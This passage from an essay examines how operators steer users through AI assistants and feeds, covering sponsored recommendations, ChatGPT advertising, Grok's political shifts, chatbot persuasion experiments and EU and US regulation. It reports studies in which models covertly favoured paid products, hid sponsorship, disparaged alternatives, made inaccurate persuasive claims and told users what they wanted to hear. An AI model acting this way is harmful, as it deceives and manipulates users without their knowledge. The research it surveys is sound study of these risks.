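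A quicker method is to change the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. This takes minutes, costs almost nothing and affects everyone who uses the product. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological steering, reproduces a system prompt that xAI wrote for its chatbot Grok 4. If a user tries to force a partisan reply to a subjective political question, the prompt allows the model to ignore the demand and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". But which viewpoint the model presents as non-partisan depends on how xAI trained it.

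The operator also controls retrieval, the step in which software finds web pages for the model to read. If the operator drops a newspaper from the index, that newspaper's reporting disappears from new answers without any change to the model or its instructions. Outsiders try to influence this step too. GetMint, a French start-up, told AFP it had found 90 rules for producing content that AI systems pick up (*New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*, The Straits Times).

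Finally, the operator can sell influence, either by placing a labelled advertisement beside the answer or by telling the model to favour a sponsor within it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second method by asking 23 models to recommend one of two flights, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much, but 18 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

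Claude 4.5 Opus had a low rate of sponsored recommendations, but in a related test it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. Still, the differences between them suggest that developers can train a model to put the user first.

Users have some defence if they ask for a table comparing the options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test and found that such a request, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But users are unlikely to make the request unless they suspect a bias or already know that it works.

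### Steering people towards a sponsored book

Wu and colleagues tested models without human customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations. Its 2,012 participants, all regular eBook readers in the US, had to choose a book to receive after the study from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In every version the software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would pick a sponsored book by chance.

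| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

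(The accuracy figure is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

Putting sponsored books first, on the search page or in the chat, made little difference to what people chose. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised the share of sponsored books chosen from 26.8% to 61.2%, with the same chat interface. The result was similar for all five models. Most people didn't notice the persuasion, and only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

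In the transcripts, the models almost always praised sponsored books more warmly and described them at greater length, by 67 words on average. They also attached warnings to the other books or dismissed them in a flat sentence. Conversations in which the models disparaged the alternatives more were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics as each conversation went along. The models rarely made outright false claims, so fact-checking would have caught little.

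Labels did not significantly reduce the effect. The measured drop was 5.7 points, with a margin of error ranging from no drop to a drop of about 12 points, so labels may help a little. This comparison is slightly less secure than the others because the labelled version ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one. An earlier experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), also found that users struggled to detect advertising in a chatbot's answers.

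I would be careful about applying the 61.2% to real shopping. The participants were choosing a free book and don't seem to have cared much which one they got. Between 61% and 70% of people in each group took a dollar instead when offered one, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People spending their own money on a laptop would presumably compare more carefully. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice, but it doesn't show that the person ends up worse off, because the sponsored books were picked at random and were no worse on average than the rest.

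On the other hand, a real advertiser could match products to each customer, and a real assistant might draw on months of conversations. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most of those who had kept it still did.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August they were running in over 40 countries and generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI. Microsoft has had advertisements in its Copilot assistant since 2023, and Google places advertisements above and below its AI Overviews and, in some markets, inside them.

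When someone asks ChatGPT about a trip, a separate language model interprets the conversation and runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a simple version, the software multiplies each bid by an estimate of how well the advertisement fits the conversation. An insurer that bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.0 and loses to a luggage shop that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9 and scores 2.7. The shop pays $2.22, just enough to match the insurer's score (2.0 ÷ 0.9). If OpenAI's software put the shop's relevance at 0.6, the shop would score 1.8 and lose. The relevance estimate therefore gives OpenAI much the same control over advertisers that X has over posts through its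 weights.

OpenAI says it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. During its advertising test, it also kept them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. One outside analysis, reported by Search Engine Land, found that only 3.63% of ChatGPT's advertisers also appeared as sources in its answers. This fits OpenAI's account but is weak evidence for it, since an answer can favour a company without citing it.

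If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its advertisements resemble the versions of Salvi's experiment in which placement alone had little effect. Company policy separates them from the persuasive version, and that policy can change under commercial pressure. OpenAI can also extend its advertising without breaking its promise about answers. It has said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. In October it was testing advertisements that appear while the system processes a request (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

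ChatGPT also shows some users more advertisements than others. Lurie and colleagues ran 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds and collected 3,602 advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of household income lowered the odds of seeing an advertisement by about 2%, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. At that rate, an extra $50,000 would cut the odds by more than half. If advertising ever affected ChatGPT's answers, poorer users would probably be affected more.

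### Setting a chatbot's political line

The same controls can shape political answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model might slant a political answer towards a party that has paid the company, or towards the views of the company's owners. There is little evidence of slanting for payment. Most of the public evidence of slanting towards owners' views concerns Musk's Grok.

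In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts. That July the company added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI removed the line, apologised and blamed outdated code, so it is unclear how much the new instruction contributed. Both episodes show how quickly hidden text can change what a very large audience reads, though neither result looked like a competent attempt at persuasion.

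*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by testing Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July on the same conversations about abortion, using simulated users with different political identities. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its early answers. Grok 4.3 took one for 34% of strongly liberal users at the first test question, and it also did so for conservatives more often than Grok 3 had. The change matches Musk's public statements, but the audit cannot show what caused it, and nobody can repeat the test because xAI has withdrawn Grok 3.

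The audit also found that, of the assistants tested, only Grok carried a user's identity in the abortion conversation over into its answers on gun control. This looks more like telling people what they want to hear than like an owner's propaganda, which would push everyone's answers the same way. It might still drive left and right further apart.

Musk's politics may have more effect on Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. He had earlier urged people to stop donating to Wikipedia, which he called "Wokepedia" (quoted in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026)). *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how the two encyclopedias report that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban in 2019. Wikipedia describes the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia introduces the governor as "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A program for classifying political text estimated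 the probability that the author supports conservatives as near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's. This single comparison is weak evidence, and Grokipedia's description may well be accurate.

The larger concern is that such wording can reach people who have never used an xAI product, because other companies' assistants retrieve pages from Grokipedia. AI systems had cited it some 356,000 times by March 2026. On Wikipedia, articles with more revisions tend to show less bias, presumably because editors correct one another, but Grokipedia has not reviewed its users' edits since about April 2026.

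China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require all public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the state. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee turned these rules into a test, in which a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted questions include some about China's political system, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. It has to train or filter its model to give acceptable answers.

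These rules can also affect users abroad. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The download does not include filters on the developer's own website, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training unless the new operator retrains it. People outside China can at least compare its answers with those of Grok or ChatGPT. Someone in China who distrusts one approved chatbot can try another, but it will have had to pass the same test.

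## Political persuasion by chatbots

Control over a chatbot's political answers gives its owner power over voters only if talking to the chatbot changes what people think or do. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people since late 2024, usually by paying them to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Many of them shift their views. But outside the experiments, few people agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot, so control of an audience may matter more than skill at persuading it.

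### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. Its 76,977 UK participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group.

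Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. Reading 200 words by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved them 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no such advantage for conversation, but the *Science* study had far more participants and deserves more weight.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions. A typical conversation moved people by 7 to 11 points, and these changes added to that:

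| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks replies, for open models | 2.32 |
| The same, for companies' own finished models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, but post-training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.50 points, although both were probably the same size. The study estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.19 points. A developer can therefore make its chatbot much more persuasive through an ordinary update.

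Personalisation had only a small effect on persuasion, despite much worry about political microtargeting. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. An assistant that has talked with someone for months might do better, but this study gives little reason to expect that a campaign's file on a voter would make a chatbot much more persuasive.

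Packing the conversation with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight rhetorical strategies. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique built on long, empathetic listening. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instruction to use facts and evidence cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while slightly increasing Claude's.

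### How a reward model picks the reply

A reward model is a second model that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. It learned to predict how persuasive a reply would be at a given point in a conversation. In a new conversation, the chatbot writes at least 12 candidate replies to each message, and the software sends only the one that the reward model scores highest.

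Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a tax on sugary drinks and the user objects that the tax would hurt poor families. The chatbot generates three candidate replies, and a reward model predicts how many points each would shift the user's opinion. With invented scores, conceding the point and changing the subject gets 3, repeating the original argument gets 5, and citing figures on tooth decay among poor children gets 8. The user sees only the third reply and never learns about the others. The gain comes from selecting among replies rather than changing the chatbot, so it is larger when the candidates differ a lot. This may be why the method added so little to companies' finished models, which tend to give similar replies each time.

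The reward model increased persuasiveness most in small open models. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study, it raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much computing power to train. Because the Llama model is open-weight, its users can remove the safeguards, so a developer's refusal to allow political persuasion would not stop a determined campaign or foreign government.

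The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the small model relied on a large one: the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service. The result also depended on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A well-funded group could probably train a reward model from an open-weight model and pay for the conversations, but a hobbyist with a laptop could not easily do the same.

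### More claims, less accuracy

In the *Science* study, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, according to software that the researchers had checked against professional fact-checkers. The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.1 points, but that 30% of the chatbot's claims would be inaccurate.

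The false claims seem to be a by-product of the method, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). An honest campaign might therefore lose little persuasive power by checking what its chatbot tells people. But voters probably won't force it to check, because they seem not to notice when claims are false. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied.

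A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* study retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In the later study, the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 between five and ten months after the conversation. A single conversation in spring would do little to help a candidate in November, though one in the last week of a campaign might help a lot. The experiments can't show what happens to people who talk to the same assistant every day.

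The later study also compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The chatbots were 4.6 points more persuasive, even though the debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Debaters who received coaching still lost, but they tied with a chatbot that had to write about 55 words per message and take a minute and a half over each, instead of sending nearly 300 words almost at once. The chatbots' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can deliver, so it may be much weaker in a short exchange of text messages.

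### Candidates and elections

Opinions on policy are usually easier to change than loyalty to a party's candidate. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, published in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* study, Lin, Rand and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's support for a candidate. About two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. All of them knew they were talking to AI.

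Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale when the conversation was about policy. This is about four times the effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. Waldron says the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, while CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives 2.3. About a third of the US effect remained a month later.

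The effects were much larger in other contests. Chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports double-digit effects on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Part of the difference is probably that Americans had heard about Trump for years, while few can have known much about the psychedelics measure. If so, chatbots could matter most in contests that get little attention.

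In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Rand told AFP's *Studies* (2025) that the models probably reproduce a pattern in the internet text they learned from.

An average shift of 4 points on an attitude scale doesn't show how many people would change their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 in support for Harris still prefers Trump, and only people who cross the middle of the scale are likely to vote differently. Rand's figures on stated voting intentions are more useful. Roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched, as did about one in 25 in the US. But they were answering a survey question minutes after a one-sided conversation, and Rand warned that intentions differ from votes. One referee, in the reviews that *Nature* published with the paper, added that people who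 choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments.

### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and had chatbots encourage some of them to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

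There was no detectable correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how much it increased signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Emphasising facts about the issue, which works well for changing opinions, produced the smallest increase in signatures (16.2 points), while letting the model mix all the techniques produced the largest (23.7 points).

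The study compared too few conditions to rule out a moderate correlation. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to find. But in the same data, people changed their opinions more in conditions where they felt they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), and there was no such link for signing. The chatbot with the largest effect on an attitude scale may not be the one that brings out the most voters.

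The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signatures mostly among those who already did. A campaign could therefore gain from a chatbot that gets supporters to act, even if it changes no one's mind. However, signing a petition online takes a minute, and the experiment doesn't show that the same conversation would get someone to go to a polling station.

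Chatbots can also raise money. In the study with the debaters, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### How many people would take part?

In all these experiments, researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot. A campaign has to find people willing to spend time talking to its chatbot during an election. This is the main reason to doubt that chatbots will swing elections, and many of the researchers share that doubt. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that the effect of digital content on a population depends on how many people see it as well as on how strongly it persuades each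 of them.

A simple calculation separates the two:

net votes moved = electorate × share reached × net share of those reached who switch

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot reaches 1% of an electorate of 1,000,000, or 10,000 people. If a net 3% of them switch to a candidate (those who switch towards the candidate minus those who switch away), the candidate gains 300 votes. If the chatbot reaches 30% of the electorate instead, the candidate gains 9,000. The 3% has to be a share of voters, so a 3-point shift on an attitude scale cannot be used in its place.

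*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates how persuasive chatbots are and how much it would cost to win votes with them. In survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. On the issue the researchers followed up, support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has a 5% chance of winning a vote, a vote costs about $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people do paid surveys, reduced it to $48.

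The researchers estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. Chatbots look cheaper almost entirely because the researchers assumed that chatbots would keep their whole survey effect in the real world, while advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts. Their median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers chose the low figure because field experiments usually find that campaigns have very small effects. But chatbots would probably lose some of their effect outside a survey too, and people recruited through Meta did engage less than those on Prolific. The study provides stronger evidence that conversations are expensive to obtain than that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than advertising.

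The study also shows how hard it is to persuade voters with chatbots at scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that if half of American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would win about 57,000 votes nationwide.

In the 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues found that newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The earlier finding that chatbots only match advertisements is therefore out of date. But doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would only raise the 300 votes in the example to 600, and a campaign would still have to get people to reply.

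The 2026 US midterms provide some evidence from real campaigns. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts and that its AI agents had had over 35,000 conversations with voters, a little over 1% of the number of texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations (1.7%). At the invented switching rate of 3%, those conversations would have gained Parsi 12 votes.

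These figures come from the campaign and its suppliers, and none of them measures whether anyone voted differently. Campaigns can also use such a tool to learn about voters. Parsi's campaign received every conversation, with a score for how closely each voter agreed with him, and he phoned people who strongly disagreed. For a small campaign, learning what voters care about may be worth more than the few votes the chatbot wins directly.

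### Persuasive skill and control of the audience

The exposure problem is much smaller for a company whose assistant people already use. Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). No campaign had to text or pay him. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. The Massachusetts result suggests people may be easier to persuade in such races. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center, and 42% of those users search for information with them.

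Nothing in NPR's account suggests that OpenAI was trying to influence Johnson. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't say how to vote and offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worried instead that a chatbot might select information that makes people more confident in what they already believed. This would not benefit any particular party.

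An owner who did want to favour a candidate would have to be careful not to make the chatbot seem biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated a chatbot as less persuasive, and were less willing to repeat the exercise, when researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. But this effect depends on users noticing the bias, and most people in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not notice that a chatbot was steering them.

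A slightly biased assistant with a large audience could shift more votes than a far more persuasive chatbot with a small one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant reaches 30% of the 1,000,000 voters in the earlier example and a net 0.5% of them switch. This moves 1,500 votes, five times as many as a campaign chatbot that reaches 1% and persuades a net 3%.

The ability to persuade is spreading. The small Llama model is one sign of this. Another is that the commercial models in the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues argued for their assigned side in all but one conversation. Rival campaigns can therefore use similar chatbots, and some of their effects will cancel out. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents.

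They also point out that suppliers would still have power of their own if campaigns had equal access, because a developer decides which positions its models will argue for. The Llama result suggests that campaigns can get around such a decision by using an open-weight model. They would still need to find people to talk to it, whereas the companies behind the popular assistants already have users.

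## Rules and designs that limit control over attention

A company that runs a popular feed or assistant can steer a large audience by changing a few settings. Laws and new designs can restrict those settings, give someone else control of them, let outsiders check them, or strengthen the websites that the company depends on. Most of these measures are recent. There is some evidence that companies comply when a court or regulator pushes them, but much less evidence that users become harder to steer as a result.

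### Feeds without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that these services must always offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling, which roughly means one that isn't personalised. If someone chooses that version, the company can no longer use a profile of them to decide what comes first. The company still runs the feed, though, and could fill it with whatever is generally popular.

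A Dutch case shows how the design of an opt-out can limit users' control over their feeds. Facebook and Instagram users could choose an unprofiled feed, but the apps returned to the profiled one whenever someone visited another section or reopened the app, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Dwangsommen voor Meta tot 10 miljoen euro voor aanpassing Facebook en Instagram*. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to keep users' choice in place. An appeals court upheld the order in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because Meta had made many but not all of the changes.

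By August Meta seemed to be complying with the whole order, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The rollout was slow, and at least 4% of users still saw the old design two months after many others had the new one. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch supreme court. The ruling applies only to users in the Netherlands (CNA, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*).

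The DSA also requires yearly outside audits, which might have caught the problem without a lawsuit. But *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of these audits, reports that Meta's auditors at EY found that users could select their preferred feed at any time and reach the setting easily. The auditors checked that the control existed and overlooked how people experience it. (They and the court may have examined different versions of the apps.)

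### Why labels and off-switches may disappoint

Even a switch that works may not undo the algorithm's earlier influence. On X, turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, probably because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. If that explanation is right, an unprofiled feed protects new users more than existing ones. An optional feed also protects only those who choose it. Making the unprofiled feed the default for new accounts might do more than improving the switch, but the X experiment can't confirm this because it studied people who already had accounts.

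"Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence on which book people chose. Readers learn from the label that someone has paid for the recommendation, but they don't learn the good points of the other books, which the chatbot has left out or played down. Even suspicious readers therefore have little basis for comparison. Asking a second assistant with no sponsor might help more, but it takes effort, and few people will bother if the first answer seems fine.

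Users are also unlikely to demand better controls when they can't tell what they are missing. Most people whose AI Overviews disappeared didn't notice. Disclosure may therefore be more useful to researchers and regulators, who can compare thousands of feeds or answers, than to someone reading only one.

### Risk duties and access to data

The DSA obliges the largest services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and media pluralism. This duty can cover the formula a service uses to rank content. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The feed shows people who watch videos about sadness or body image more and more of them, and the Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk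 properly nor did enough to reduce it.

TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. The European Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want. In a weighted score like X's, this would mean setting the weight on viewing time to zero and increasing the size of the weights on users' stated preferences. X has instead been relying more on predictions of how long people will watch. A senior EU official admitted that the TikTok case targets a business model based on engagement, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

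TikTok can still contest the finding, which concerns mental health, not political influence. The Commission's inquiry into the visibility of political content on Facebook and Instagram was still open at the end of November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. By then the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the DSA but fined only three companies, as inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports. The fines were €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X.

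The European Commission fined X in December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. The decision addressed ranking in one respect, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). X makes paying subscribers' replies more visible, so the Commission concluded that subscribers can "pay for reach". But more than three years after it began supervising large platforms, the Commission has not fined a social network for how its algorithm treats political views.

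The rules on data access may matter more in the long run. Researchers can ask for any publicly accessible data on a large service, and those who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. If researchers can obtain internal records of ranking changes, these could help show whether a tilt in a feed is deliberate, which outside audits could not settle for X.

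Companies can also comply with the wording of a rule while the activity it targets continues in forms the rule does not cover. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found no sign that the platform profiled minors for formal advertisements, which the DSA prohibits. The audit still reports a significant enforcement gap, because the law's definition of an advertisement leaves out other commercial content.

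### Chatbots under European law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to get this status. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. There is therefore no evidence yet of what the duties will change.

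It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of its advertisements.

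Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* says that designated services with recommender systems must offer a version without profiling. This requirement suits chatbots less well than feeds, because a chatbot that knows nothing about the user can still favour a party or sponsor as a result of its post-training or system prompt. Only the risk duties and researchers' access seem likely to address that kind of steering.

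The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly by banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban took effect in February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

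The ban's harm condition probably excludes most of what the experiments on chatbots have measured. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to take a free book of average quality has lost very little. A voter nudged by an assistant towards another candidate has not clearly suffered significant harm either, even if a few thousand such voters decide the election. The ban fits cases in which a system badly hurts particular people, such as when a chatbot deceives someone into handing over their savings, but it fits poorly where the effect on each person is small and the power comes from the number of people affected.

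### What American law allows

In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, leaves much less room for rules on ranking. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state can't override those choices just to get a better balance of views.

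The majority said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to any content standards, and that gap has become more important. Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately asked whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the judgement to AI. X's new ranker, which learned from users' reactions, seems close to the case the court left open, though X could answer that it still chooses the weights.

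Congress took another approach with TikTok by targeting its ownership. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because of the risk that China could collect Americans' data. A year later a joint venture took over the US app's data and recommendation algorithm. ByteDance kept just under 20%, and the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took 15% each.

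TikTok's new owner can adjust the ranking in the same ways the old one could. Within days of the handover, some users complained that posts critical of President Trump were getting no views, and TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. The complaints don't show that anyone suppressed the posts, but users still can't check, just as they couldn't under the previous owner.

### Letting users choose who ranks

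Another option is "middleware", a design in which outside organisations offer their own rankings of a platform's posts and users choose among them. An owner who changed the weights in the platform's default ranking would then affect only the people who still used it.

The social network Bluesky already works partly in this way. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed provider's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. According to *Paper Skygest* (2026), Bluesky places no constraints on this list. The paper describes one such feed, Skygest, which shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. Skygest spread as users recommended it to one another.

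Middleware is technically feasible, at least on a network built for it. X and Facebook have little reason to offer it, because their advertising depends on controlling the feed. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank posts on X without the platform's cooperation, but such extensions don't work in phone apps, and a platform can change its website in ways that break them.

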